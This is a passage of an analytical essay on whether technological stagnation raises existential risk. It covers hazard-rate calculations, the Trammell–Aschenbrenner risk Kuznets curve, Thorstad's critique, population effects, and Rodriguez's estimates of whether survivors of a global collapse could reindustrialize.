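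The argument depends on stagnation lasting, but past stagnations were regional. According to What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, scientific progress in the Muslim world slowed markedly sometime between 1200 and 1400. In the eighteenth century, Ottoman presses printed around 50,000 books while European presses printed a billion. Progress continued elsewhere, and other societies could later adopt the results. A worldwide halt would prevent this, but a single society that restarted progress could end the stagnation for all.

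A small chance of a very long stagnation can account for much of the risk of catastrophe. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that stagnation lasts 200 years and a 10 percent chance that it lasts 10,000. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of one before stagnation ends is about 26 percent, and more than a third of that comes from the 10,000-year case. Applying the same annual risk to the average length of 1,180 years would give 69 percent, which is far too high because the stagnation would probably last only 200 years.

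### How large the yearly risk is

If the hazard rate of catastrophe stays constant at *h*, the cumulative chance reaches 10 percent at time 0.105/*h* and 50 percent at time 0.693/*h*.

| Hazard per year | Chance per century | Years until the chance is 10% | Years until even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 105 | 690 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1,050 | 6,900 |
| 0.0077% | 0.8% | 1,370 | 9,000 |
| 0.000115% (1 in 870,000) | 0.01% | 92,000 | 600,000 |

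*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) assumes a hazard of 0.1 percent today, to match a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 work on climate policy. The third rate comes from *What We Owe The Future*, which combined 2021 forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus to estimate a 0.6 percent risk that an engineered pandemic would kill at least 95 percent of people by 2100. That estimate covers only one danger, and some people would survive it.

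The last rate is an upper bound on natural extinction risk, which Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated in 2019 from the record of past catastrophes and the survival of other mammals. At that rate, humanity has at most an 11 percent chance of dying out from natural causes within 100,000 years. The supervolcano or asteroid that ends a stagnant humanity in the Effective Altruism Forum essay is therefore the smaller danger. Stagnation seriously threatens survival only if the dangers that people create are much larger than the natural ones.

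Uncertainty about the annual risk of catastrophe makes very long survival more likely than the average risk suggests. If annual risks of 0.1 percent and 0.001 percent are equally plausible, the chance of catastrophe within 10,000 years is about 55 percent. If the annual risk were known to be the average of the two, the chance would be more than 99 percent.

### Risk from waiting and risk from inventing

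These calculations assume that danger builds up with time. Some dangers instead come from taking a step that nobody has taken before. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the first kind state risk, because it depends on the state of technology, and the second transition risk. A nuclear arsenal carries state risk every year it exists. An experiment that might release a new kind of pathogen carries transition risk, and the danger ends if the experiment goes well.

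Economist Li Gan explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that slower AI progress spreads the same steps over more months, which adds state risk and leaves the risk of the steps unchanged. A complete pause removes the risk of new steps while it lasts, but the risk from existing systems continues.

Suppose a new technology, such as superintelligence, has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe when it arrives, and otherwise permanently ends the yearly risk of catastrophe that civilization already faces. Forgoing it is safer until the accumulated yearly risk equals *p*. If *p* is 10 percent, that takes 105 years at a yearly risk of 0.1 percent and about 1,050 years at 0.01 percent. If the technology would only halve the yearly risk, both periods double, and if it would leave the yearly risk unchanged, forgoing it is always safer.

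In their 2024 paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that complete stagnation is the safest path if all the danger comes from new inventions. But slowing progress doesn't change the total risk if society eventually makes all the same inventions and each carries the same risk however quickly it follows the last one. Slowing down reduces the total only if inventions are more dangerous when they come close together.

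In a newer version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) combine both kinds of risk. They say the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high." In a passage quoted by the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they say this rate is positive as long as there is any state risk, and that stagnation is safe only if current technology poses no such risk.

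### Why richer societies might become safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a model in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology, so total risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there. If a dangerous range of technology levels carries a hazard of 0.2 percent a year, a society has an 18 percent chance of catastrophe if it takes 100 years to get through and a 9.5 percent chance if it takes 50. A society that stops partway through keeps the hazard forever, so a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. They compare this to living through the past century again and again. The hazard may have been much lower in 1924, but repeating the nuclear standoffs that followed enough times would presumably end in disaster.

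This model includes nothing that would end the dangerous stretch. Their second model includes a reason it might end, which is that society can trade consumption for safety. A planner decides what share of potential income people may consume and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky products or paying for pandemic detection. In their simulation, the hazard is proportional to the level of technology and to the square of the share consumed. If technology doubles and people spend all the extra income on safety, the hazard falls by half.

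At first, people are so poor that the planner gives up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so the planner gives up more and more consumption for safety. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve that economists have drawn for pollution. Faster growth raises the yearly risk at first but makes it start falling sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes this trade-off as larger annual risks in exchange for fewer years of risk.

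In the simulation, technology grows by 2 percent a year. The annual risk of catastrophe is about 0.1 percent today, peaks at a little under 0.2 percent in about 25 years, and then falls, eventually halving about every 170 years. The chance that civilization survives forever is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, so modest changes in the speed of progress matter little, but a permanent halt would reduce it to zero.

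In Charles Jones's model, income in a society with a shrinking population levels off at 1.6 to 1.9 times today's level. By Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formulas, the risk of catastrophe in that society would stay at 0.17 to 0.18 percent a year, close to its peak, and the cumulative risk would reach 50 percent after about 400 years. The planner in their model would do little or nothing to reduce the risk, because people would never become rich enough to want more safety. However, the timing of the peak is an assumption, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose their numbers partly to make the curve easy to see.

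A constant population does little better. Survival in this simulation requires technology to rise more than 32-fold whenever the elapsed time doubles. Under Jones's equation, a constant population's income rises by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4 per doubling. After 1,000 years, income would have tripled, the risk of catastrophe would still be about 0.16 percent a year, and the chance that a catastrophe had already happened would be roughly 80 percent. If the model is right, a tool-only civilization would need growth that continues at a steady percentage rate to be safe, and stabilizing its population would not be enough.

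### What has to be true for growth to bring safety

In the model, the planner spends enough on safety only if each doubling of consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar by more than half. In the simulation, the value falls by a factor of 2.8, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as a central estimate from the economic literature. If it fell by half or less, a catastrophe would be certain with or without growth, and faster growth could even shorten the time civilization is expected to last.

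For growth to help, safety spending also has to work. If no amount of extra income could offset the dangers of new technology, people could survive only by reducing their consumption toward nothing.

The most doubtful part of the model is its assumption that a planner weighs safety sensibly. Carl Shulman, quoted in a comment on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of Aschenbrenner's early draft, objected that the draft treats policy on existential risk as one decision by the whole world. In reality, countries compete, and each bears the full burden of its own caution while sharing the benefit with everyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the predicted fall in risk. Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of world output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner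 think this greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and spending that also serves other purposes.

Poor policy removes the main reason to expect growth to make the world safe. It does not necessarily make stagnation safer, though, because a government that neglects the risks of growth may neglect the risks of existing weapons too.

For acceleration to lower the risk, all the relevant technologies also have to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves over time, as institutions learn, while technology only adds danger. Faster technology then turns a chance of survival into certain catastrophe. By the same logic, a society could stop inventing and still become safer, so technological stagnation makes catastrophe inevitable only if safety stagnates as well. If the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and better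 treaties, inspections and laboratory practices reduce it by 1 percent of its value every year, the total chance of catastrophe over all time is only about 10 percent. If they reduce it by 0.1 percent of its value every year, the total is 63 percent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a broad slowdown in technology, whereas a ban on superintelligence restricts one technology. They say their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies, and they favor targeted measures that do little to slow general progress. Their model therefore counts against a ban only to the extent that tools cannot keep the rest of technology growing without superintelligence.

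Another problem, raised in a comment in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, is that if the present risk is low, more growth would first raise it, possibly to a very high peak, before lowering it. Today's hazard is one of the least certain numbers in the argument, so it is hard to say where humanity is on this path.

### Will the risk ever be low?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that today's high risk will give way to a safer period. His *High Risk, Low Reward*, which Harris (2023) condenses in *Summary*, examines the "time of perils" hypothesis that humanity is passing through a short period of high risk. He takes the hypothesis to mean that this period will last less than 50 centuries and that the risk will then be less than 1 percent per century. One percent per century is about 0.01 percent a year, a tenth of the hazard that Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume for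 today.

Thorstad considers three reasons to believe that the risk will fall. The first is that humanity will grow wiser, by becoming better coordinated or more patient. Some countries already contain 15 percent of the world's people, so he doubts that wider coordination would reduce the risk enough, and he thinks governments are unlikely to become much more patient than their voters. The second is that people will settle other planets. Settlement would protect against some disasters but probably not against bioterrorism or a hostile AI.

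Thorstad regards the Kuznets curve as the best of the three, but objects that risk in Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft comes from consumption, when the worst dangers plausibly come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner rebuilt the model so that technology drives the hazard, and believe this answers the objection. Thorstad's other objections still apply, because the new model also assumes that safety spending works and that policy is close to optimal.

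If he is right, growth loses much of its advantage over stagnation. With a constant risk of 20 percent per century, humanity can expect about four more centuries. An invention that permanently reduced the risk to 10 percent would raise that to about nine. The gain is large, but far smaller than the immense future that leads some longtermists to consider stagnation nearly as bad as extinction.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the time of perils, which one reader of Harris's summary called the main reason people believe the time of perils hypothesis. A tool-only civilization would give up that route, and its hope of reaching a very low risk would rest on wealth, wisdom and ordinary technology, which Thorstad considers weak grounds for that hope.

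### When danger depends on the number of people

Population decline can also lower the risk. Kevin Kuruc argues that a smaller population merely lives through history more slowly, except when dangers arrive on a fixed date. *Population Flows and the Speed of History* (Kuruc, 2023) examines dangers that people bring on themselves. If technology reaches a level at which one person in 100,000 is evil enough to build a weapon that kills everyone, then on average 100,000 people live before the end comes, whether they live all at once or a few at a time. The same holds if a particular invention destroys humanity, since a smaller population takes longer to make it.

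Kuruc concludes that a larger population is valuable in his model only because humanity faces existential risks that humans do not cause. The value of adding a person equals the chance that such a risk ends humanity, multiplied by the wellbeing of the last person to live. If humans cause nearly all existential risk, as the natural extinction rate suggests, that value is small.

The link between population decline and catastrophe is weaker if the annual risk of catastrophe is proportional to the number of people, because the risk then falls as the population does. If the risk is 0.1 percent a year today and the population declines by 1 percent a year, the total chance of catastrophe over all time is about 10 percent, although the population eventually vanishes anyway. If the population instead settled at one billion, the risk would be about 0.01 percent a year, and the chance of catastrophe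 would reach 50 percent after roughly 6,000 years.

Not every danger declines with population. The risk of nuclear war, for example, depends on the number of nuclear-armed states and the relations between them, which need not change as populations shrink. A smaller population could also find the same disaster harder to survive, as Michael Geruso and Dean Spears fear. The risk of catastrophe might therefore fall as a society shrinks, but probably by a smaller proportion than its population.

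### Which defenses need new knowledge

The argument that stagnation prolongs exposure assumes that the missing defenses have not been invented yet, but for several dangers, people already know what to do and would mainly have to pay for it.

Astronomers have found most of the near-Earth asteroids large enough to cause a global disaster, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. Deflecting a larger asteroid, or one found with little warning, would require better technology. That technology could be dangerous, because anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth may be able to push one toward it. Thorstad uses this danger as an example of a risk that more safety spending might not reduce. A shrinking population would find asteroid surveys harder to pay for. A program that costs $1 billion a year costs 12 cents per person today but would cost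 $10 per person in a population of 100 million.

Food reserves need no new science, and their size can shrink with the population. A person can live for a year on about 225 kilograms of grain. A year's supply for everyone alive would be roughly two thirds of a year's cereal harvest, and at $250 a ton it would cost about half a percent of one year's world output, not counting storage. Australia's farms already produce about six times as many calories as its people consume, and New Zealand's about four times, according to What We Owe The Future. Reserves could keep many more people alive after a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption, though they would not prevent either.

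Governments reduced the world's nuclear stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 through treaties and political decisions. A stagnant society could make further cuts without inventing anything, though it could also rebuild the stockpile.

Engineered pandemics are the hardest case. Existing methods can produce vaccines against new diseases, and in 2020 regulators authorized the first COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery. Wastewater monitoring, stockpiles of protective masks and better ventilation also rely on familiar technology. But a pathogen designed to spread quickly could kill very many people before a vaccine was ready, and developing and producing vaccines faster would probably take further research. The threat would also grow even if frontier research stopped, because known techniques for altering pathogens would keep getting cheaper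 and reach more people. A tool-only civilization could direct its remaining researchers and narrow AI systems toward this problem, which would take much less research than keeping the whole economy growing.

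## Whether survivors of a collapse could rebuild

A catastrophe would permanently end a tool-only civilization only if every survivor died or their descendants never regained industry. Luisa Rodriguez studied both possibilities with funding from the Forethought Foundation. Wiblin and Harris (2021) write in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, the write-up of a podcast interview, that she may have spent more time on them than anyone else. She expects that humanity would survive and rebuild, though she calls some of the guesses behind her figures very speculative.

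### Surviving the first decades

In a 2020 post, Rodriguez considered three disasters and judged how likely each was to cause extinction within about a generation.

| People killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
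| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. Survivors would not have to live off the land immediately, because shops, grain stores and warehouses would still hold supplies, which she estimates would last between a year and a decade. She calls this interval the grace period, a term from Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist whose book *The Knowledge* explains how to rebuild technology from scratch. Between 1 and 2 billion people are already subsistence farmers and would not need to learn how to grow food.

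Rodriguez also argues that survivors would live in many separate places. Suppose 8 million people remain, in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. The chance that all 800 die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance is about 45 percent, but she doubts that such large groups would nearly always fail. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) likewise notes that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people inhabit.

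Multiplying together each group's chance of dying out gives the risk of extinction only if the groups fail independently. If there is a 5 percent chance that a single cause, such as a pathogen that persists in wild animals, kills every group, the risk of extinction is at least 5 percent however many groups there are. People also do badly in unfamiliar places. More than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did.

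A catastrophe would be more dangerous if the population had already declined. One that kills 99.99 percent of 8 billion people leaves 800,000. If the population had first shrunk to 100 million, which takes about 500 years at 1.6 children per woman, the same catastrophe would leave 10,000. Rodriguez thinks extinction is about as likely as not at that size.

### How long rebuilding might take

Rodriguez examined rebuilding in a draft she wrote in 2019 and 2020 and published about two years later. She assumed a severe case, in which the survivors' descendants lose both farming and industry and have to start again as hunter-gatherers. She then asked how soon each step of the recovery would come if history ran again.

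Farming would probably return quickly. After the last ice age ended around 11,700 years ago and the climate became mild and stable, people in several separate regions began to farm within about 5,000 years of one another. Rodriguez infers that starting to farm takes little luck once the climate permits it, and that survivors could resume farming within years.

Whether survivors could industrialize again is harder to judge because industry arose only once, roughly 10,000 years after farming. Rodriguez treats its arrival as a random event, equally likely in any year. With an average wait of 10,000 years, 90 percent of histories would reach industry between 500 and 30,000 years after farming. In her pessimistic case, only a tenth of histories would industrialize as early as ours did, and the average wait is about 90,000 years.

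Survivors would have advantages that the first farmers lacked, and a few disadvantages. Rodriguez expresses each as a multiple of the original speed.

| Difference from the first time | Speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Leftover machines and materials, but fewer easily accessible natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books and memory | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
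| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All combined | 2.7 to 90 times |

She writes that she added these multipliers, but she actually multiplied them, which is correct. Dividing the average waits by 2.7 and by 90 gives a recovery time of 100 to 3,700 years in her main case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in her pessimistic one. In the 2021 interview she was more optimistic and estimated a couple of thousand years at most.

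Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, such as property rights and respect for the scientific method. Rodriguez argues that these outlast tools, since many modern norms have religious origins and Western political institutions resemble early Roman ones. But people who have forgotten how to farm have probably forgotten the scientific method too, so this multiplier is hard to justify from her severe starting point. Without it, the combined speed-up ranges from 0.5 to 9, and a value below 1 means recovery could take longer than the original climb. Recovery would then take 1,100 to 18,000 years in the main case and 10,000 to 165,000 in the pessimistic one.

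Recovery might also be slower than her range for population growth suggests. In the interview she calculated that a population could recover from a 90 percent loss in about 100 years at the fastest rate on record, 2.2 percent a year, and in about 240 years at the pace of earlier farmers, which implies growth of about 1 percent a year. According to What We Owe The Future, the world's population grew by only about 0.04 percent a year between 10,000 BC and 1700, and at that rate recovery would take 5,800 years. Survivors with empty land, good seed and basic hygiene should multiply much faster than that, but only if they have large families. A commenter on Rodriguez's draft worries that they might not, because birth rates had already fallen below replacement before the disaster.

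### The odds of recovering in time

A slow recovery leaves more time for something to kill off the survivors' descendants. Rodriguez took the natural risk of extinction from *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). The genus *Homo* has existed for about 2 million years. If the risk were 1 in 870,000 a year, the genus would have had only a 10 percent chance of lasting that long, so the true risk is probably lower. The 200,000-year record of *Homo sapiens* alone gives a weaker limit of 1 in 87,000 a year by the same test. If we exclude only risks that would have given our species less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long, the limit rises to 1 in 14,000.

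Humanity's long history is evidence that the risk is low, even though nobody could study this question unless their ancestors had survived. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used several models to test whether this selection effect undermines the evidence. In a dangerous world, the few lineages that evolved scientists would mostly be those that did so unusually fast, so they would look back on a short history. Humanity's long history would lose its value as evidence only if scientists took a nearly fixed length of time to evolve, which the researchers consider implausible.

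Rodriguez's odds follow from a formula. If recovery takes an average of *R* years and extinction an average of *M* years, and the chance of each stays the same from year to year, then recovery comes first with probability *M*/(*M* + *R*). The table applies this formula to her recovery times, and to the longest of them with the multiplier for institutions removed.

| Average time to recover | Extinction risk 1 in 870,000 a year | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
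|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 3,700 years | 99.6% | 96% | 79% |
| 33,000 years | 96% | 73% | 30% |
| 165,000 years | 84% | 35% | 8% |

Rodriguez puts the odds of rebuilding at 97 to 99.99 percent. Her lower figure matches a speed-up rounded from 2.7 to 3. The unrounded speed-up gives 33,000 years, which would lower that figure to 96 percent. Her draft also has a column for the 1 in 14,000 risk, where the odds in the pessimistic case range from 32 to 93 percent.

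The figure of 1 in 870,000 is an upper limit, so treating it as an estimate makes the odds of recovery look slightly too low. Leaving out human causes probably makes them look too high. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that they can give no similar guarantee for dangers our ancestors never faced, and survivors might live with engineered pathogens or an altered climate. If these added an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the odds would fall to 73 percent for a 3,700-year recovery and 23 percent for a 33,000-year one.

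The formula also assumes that people will always rebuild industry if they have enough time. If there were a 5 percent chance that some obstacle made a second industrial revolution impossible, the chance of recovery could not exceed 95 percent, even if there were no risk of extinction in the meantime. Such obstacles may matter more than the natural extinction rate.

Rodriguez no longer stands by the draft. When she published it, she warned that parts were likely to be substantially wrong and said she had come to think permanent stagnation somewhat more probable, mainly because of the risk of extreme, long-lasting climate change.

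### Was the first industrial revolution luck?

Rodriguez describes three schools of thought about what a society needed to industrialize. Some scholars believe a growing population with money to spend was enough, so industry could have started in the Roman Empire or in China under the Song dynasty, and it was bad luck that it didn't. Song China had movable type, blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines, but its growth stalled when the dynasty fell in the thirteenth century. Others think a society also needed abundant natural resources, often taken from colonies. A third group thinks industry also required institutions and a culture that rewarded invention, along with Britain's mix of high wages and cheap coal.

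Political luck may have helped Britain industrialize. Albritton Jonsson's *The Wasteman and the Carboniferous* describes an alliance of coal mine owners, canal builders and iron forgers that formed there from the early 1780s and won tariffs to support the iron industry. The Americas are the clearest sign that farming does not lead quickly to industry. Their peoples had farmed for thousands of years by 1500 and were not close to industrial technology, as MacAskill acknowledges in his notes to *What We Owe The Future*.

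A single case is weak evidence, but its timing is some evidence of how rare industry is. Suppose industry usually took millions of years to appear. At the natural extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, it would appear before extinction in only a few histories, at a random time across hundreds of thousands of years. In those histories, the chance that it appeared within the first 10,000 years of farming would be only about 1 percent. If the average wait were 10,000 years, the chance would be 63 percent. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should therefore put less than 2 percent on the rare case.

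This inference fails if industry can only arise during a short window. The stable climate that made farming possible has lasted less than 12,000 years. If earlier generations had to industrialize before the next ice age or not at all, any industrialization would have come early, so the timing of the one known case would reveal little about the odds of a second. Even if the first industrialization was lucky, survivors would have an advantage, because they would know that industry is possible and could see its remains.

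### Fuel for a second industrial revolution

Coal powered the first industrial revolution, and people have since burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. In a 2015 essay for the magazine Aeon, Dartnell asked whether a society could industrialize without fossil fuels. His answer was "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult", according to *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*, from the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. Factories need heat even more than they need electricity, because smelting metal, making glass and producing cement take high temperatures, and fossil fuels supply most of that heat today.

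Dartnell later told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that the essay had assumed the coal was gone. He thinks survivors would struggle to find oil but could still dig plenty of coal from open pits. The figures in MacAskill's notes support him. In 2010, surface mines could still reach coal containing about 7,800 exajoules of energy, more than the 7,400 exajoules the world obtained from fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. The North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming alone holds about 24 exajoules, over half of what the world used between 1800 and 1850.

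Survivors will have that coal only if people leave it in the ground. The world now burns roughly 165 exajoules of coal a year, and surface mines would run out within 50 years if they supplied all of it. Much of it comes from underground, so the surface coal will last longer than that, but a tool-only civilization might last for centuries and use it up before collapsing. The coal is also concentrated in a few countries, and Dartnell points out that a recovering society might not have an open pit within walking distance. Australia has surface coal and far more farmland than its people need, which makes it one of the better places to rebuild.

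Charcoal is the main substitute for coal in smelting, and Brazil still uses it to make a large fraction of its steel. A hectare of managed woodland in a temperate climate yields about a ton of charcoal a year, enough to smelt roughly a ton of iron in a good furnace. The world made about 40 million tons of iron in 1900. Smelting it all with charcoal would have taken about 40 million hectares of woodland, or 1 percent of today's forests. A small industrial society could therefore smelt all the iron it needed with charcoal.

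Replacing coal for every purpose would be much harder. Britain dug about 50 million tons of coal in 1850, and growing enough wood to get the same energy from charcoal would have required nearly twice the country's land area. Dartnell notes that forests would spread over abandoned farms within a decade or two of a disaster, so wood would be plentiful at first. As the population grew, people would need the land for food again and would face the same kind of wood shortage that raised prices in Elizabethan England.

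A recovering society that understood electromagnetism could generate electricity by fitting generators to windmills and water wheels of medieval design. Dartnell doubts that survivors could go straight to solar panels, which need silicon almost as pure as that in computer chips. Mirrors are easier to make and can concentrate sunlight to drive a steam turbine. Argentina and Brazil industrialized mainly on hydropower, oil and gas rather than coal, but they could buy machinery from countries that had already industrialized with coal.

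Limited fuel would seriously slow recovery but probably not prevent it, at least for a first collapse within the next century or so. Survivors with surface coal could repeat much of the original path to industrialization, while those without it would probably have to industrialize more slowly and with fewer people.

### Metals, fertilizer and a warmer climate

Metals are a smaller problem than fuel, because using metal does not destroy it. Dartnell says that even heavily corroded metal is in effect a rich ore, so people using techniques from the 1600s could smelt the remains of a skyscraper 1,000 years after the collapse. The world's buildings, machines and vehicles contain roughly 30 billion tons of steel. If 99 percent of people died, there would be almost 400 tons for each survivor.

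Some leftover objects would save generations of work. Engineers took 200 to 300 years to develop a precise metal screw thread, which machine tools need to cut other precise parts. A survivor who found one good lead screw could copy it. Rodriguez mentions a machinist who built a complete metalworking shop in the 1980s from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. Some materials would be harder to get, though, than they were the first time. Miners have already removed most of the sulfur from easily accessible volcanic deposits, so survivors would have to make sulfuric acid from pyrite, which requires better chemistry. Rubber trees grow in only a few parts of the tropics, so most survivors could get new tires only through long-distance trade.

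Phosphorus is the hardest fertilizer to obtain. Farmers can get potassium from wood ash and nitrogen from manure, but much of the phosphorus they spread washes away. Small farms could use crushed bones, and larger ones would eventually need to mine phosphate rock. Rodriguez believes enough rock remains to support farming for several centuries. A civilization that stagnated for 1,000 years before it collapsed might leave much less, though a small population could get its phosphorus from recycled waste for a long time.

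Climate is the obstacle that changed Rodriguez's mind. Burning 3 trillion tons of carbon, a rough estimate of all the fossil fuels, would raise carbon dioxide to about 1,600 parts per million, almost four times today's level. By the method in MacAskill's notes, which uses the best estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the world would warm by about 6 degrees Celsius. MacAskill's best guess is that this warming would barely fade over 10,000 years, because melting ice sheets would offset the cooling from falling carbon dioxide and the disappearance of other greenhouse gases.

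Farming would still be possible in much of the world. The major crops die at temperatures between 40 and 50°C. Even with 15°C of warming, far more than expected, only parts of the tropics would cross those limits for some of the year, and North America, Europe and China would not. But most studies of crop yields assume modern farmers, who can irrigate, fertilize and change crops. People relearning agriculture would be more vulnerable to droughts and to year-to-year swings in weather. Past emissions would help them in one way, because they have probably delayed the next ice age by tens of thousands of years.

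Heavy use of coal before a collapse would make recovery harder by using up the best fuel and leaving a worse climate for farmers.

### What the survivors would know

Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 700,000 of them in countries that neither have nuclear weapons nor belong to a nuclear alliance. MacAskill counts at least 230,000 in his notes, using a stricter definition of alliance and incomplete data. About 80,000 are in countries with very dry regions that a nuclear war would probably spare, and paper can last for centuries there. Either count is large enough that some books would survive almost any disaster.

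Books would not survive a very slow recovery unless people copied them. If the number of libraries in dry countries started at 80,000 and halved every century, 78 would remain after 1,000 years and none after about 1,700. Rodriguez's shorter recovery times fall within that span, but her pessimistic ones mostly do not. Survivors would therefore need scribes or printers within the first few centuries, and a reason to keep copying books.

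Dartnell argues that libraries are badly organized for beginners. A modern textbook explains how people make something now, with tools and materials that survivors would not have. Survivors would need instructions in which each step uses only what the previous step produced. Some ideas are valuable even without such a sequence. Germ theory would have saved a great many lives at almost any time in history. Dartnell made glass in a weekend from sand, seashells and soda ash, and argues that the Romans could have built a microscope if someone had told them how.

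People have sometimes failed to copy technology even when they had examples of it. Europeans mostly lost the ability to make concrete after the Romans and regained it only in 1824, although they could study the Pantheon and the Colosseum. Islanders in the Vanuatu archipelago forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and were stranded for generations. Alexander Rose, the director of Long Now, says that aqueducts are worthless without a society to maintain them.

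Many skills exist only in the people who practice them. Rodriguez is somewhat reassured that the most useful knowledge is usually the most common, since general practitioners far outnumber brain surgeons. She estimates that survivors would be certain to lose essential occupations only if about 99.99 percent of people died. An occupation with one worker per 100,000 people has 80,000 workers worldwide today, and a disaster on that scale would leave eight, who would probably never meet. Small groups would then lose more skills with each generation, as the Tasmanians may have done, until their population grew.

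Survivors might also choose not to rebuild, especially if technology had caused the disaster. Rodriguez considers this choice unlikely to last, because every group would have to keep refusing the advantages of technology for thousands of years. Twenty-six countries have banned genetically modified foods, for example, but others grow them.

### Evidence from past collapses

Historical disasters show that societies can recover quickly if the rest of the world keeps functioning. The atomic bomb of 1945 killed about a third of Hiroshima's people, yet some trains ran again within two days, and by 1955 the city had more inhabitants than before the war. The Black Death killed between 23 and 60 percent of Europeans in the fourteenth century without ending European civilization. But Hiroshima could draw on the rest of Japan, and most survivors of the Black Death still knew how to farm.

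Recovery from the fall of a whole political order can take much longer. The city of Rome had about a million people in the first two centuries AD and did not reach that number again until the twentieth century. Constantinople and China remained rich and literate, and Europeans later learned from them and from the Muslim world, but survivors of a global collapse would have no such societies to learn from.

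Newer research compares many cases instead of studying one at a time. Marten Scheffer and colleagues reported in 2023 that a premodern state's risk of falling rose over roughly its first two centuries and then stayed high. In 2024, Philip Riris and colleagues studied 30,000 years of population changes in 16 regions and found that populations with more frequent downturns became better at withstanding and recovering from later ones. This suggests that most collapses are ordinary events from which people recover, but none of these populations depended on power grids or global supply chains.

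Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) argues that many past collapses left ordinary people better off, because they escaped taxes and oppressive rulers and could return to farming or foraging. He expects a modern collapse to be far worse because states now have nuclear weapons, most people depend on specialists and could not feed themselves, and the climate is changing more than it did in earlier crises. Of these three factors, only climate change directly affects whether the survivors' descendants could rebuild, since the other two mainly increase the number of deaths.

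Researchers also disagree about how large a shock would cause a global collapse. One expert told Rodriguez that some resilience specialists expect the world economy to collapse if 40 percent of people die or stop working. She and most of the experts she consulted thought some regions would keep their essential systems running even after a loss of 50 percent. If they are right, most disasters would leave an industrial society somewhere, and survivors elsewhere would not have to start from nothing.

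MacAskill writes in his book that a disaster that killed 99 percent of people would leave about 80 million, roughly as many as lived in 2500 BC, when several regions had cities and writing. Haydn Belfield, another researcher on catastrophic risk, influenced this comparison. Matthew van der Merwe, who read the manuscript, objected that a population that has shrunk to a certain size is different from one that has grown to it. Similarly, an adult who suddenly weighed as little as a healthy six-year-old would be gravely ill.

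### Repeated collapse

A society with good odds of recovering from one collapse may still not survive over the long term, because once it returned to today's level of technology it would face today's dangers again. If each collapse carries a 3 percent chance of permanent failure, the chance that at least one of ten collapses is permanent is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26 percent.

| Chance of failure each time | After 5 collapses | After 10 | After 50 |
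|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| 3% | 14% | 26% | 78% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 99.5% |

How often civilization would collapse depends on the yearly chance of disaster, which is very uncertain. At 0.1 percent a year, an industrial civilization lasts 1,000 years on average. If recovery then takes 3,700 years, about 21 cycles fit into 100,000 years, and if each recovery has a 3 percent chance of failing, the chance of a permanent collapse in that time is 47 percent. At 0.01 percent a year, only about seven cycles fit, and the chance is 20 percent.

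The chance of failing to recover probably wouldn't stay the same from one collapse to the next. Rodriguez thinks that enough natural resources remain for one recovery or a few, but is much less confident about many. If the chance of failure began at 3 percent and doubled with each collapse as people used up the surface coal, the chance of at least one failure in five collapses would be 68 percent, compared with 14 percent if it stayed at 3 percent. Learning could lower the chance of failure, because a society that had rebuilt once would know which methods worked, might have better records, and might already run on wind and water.

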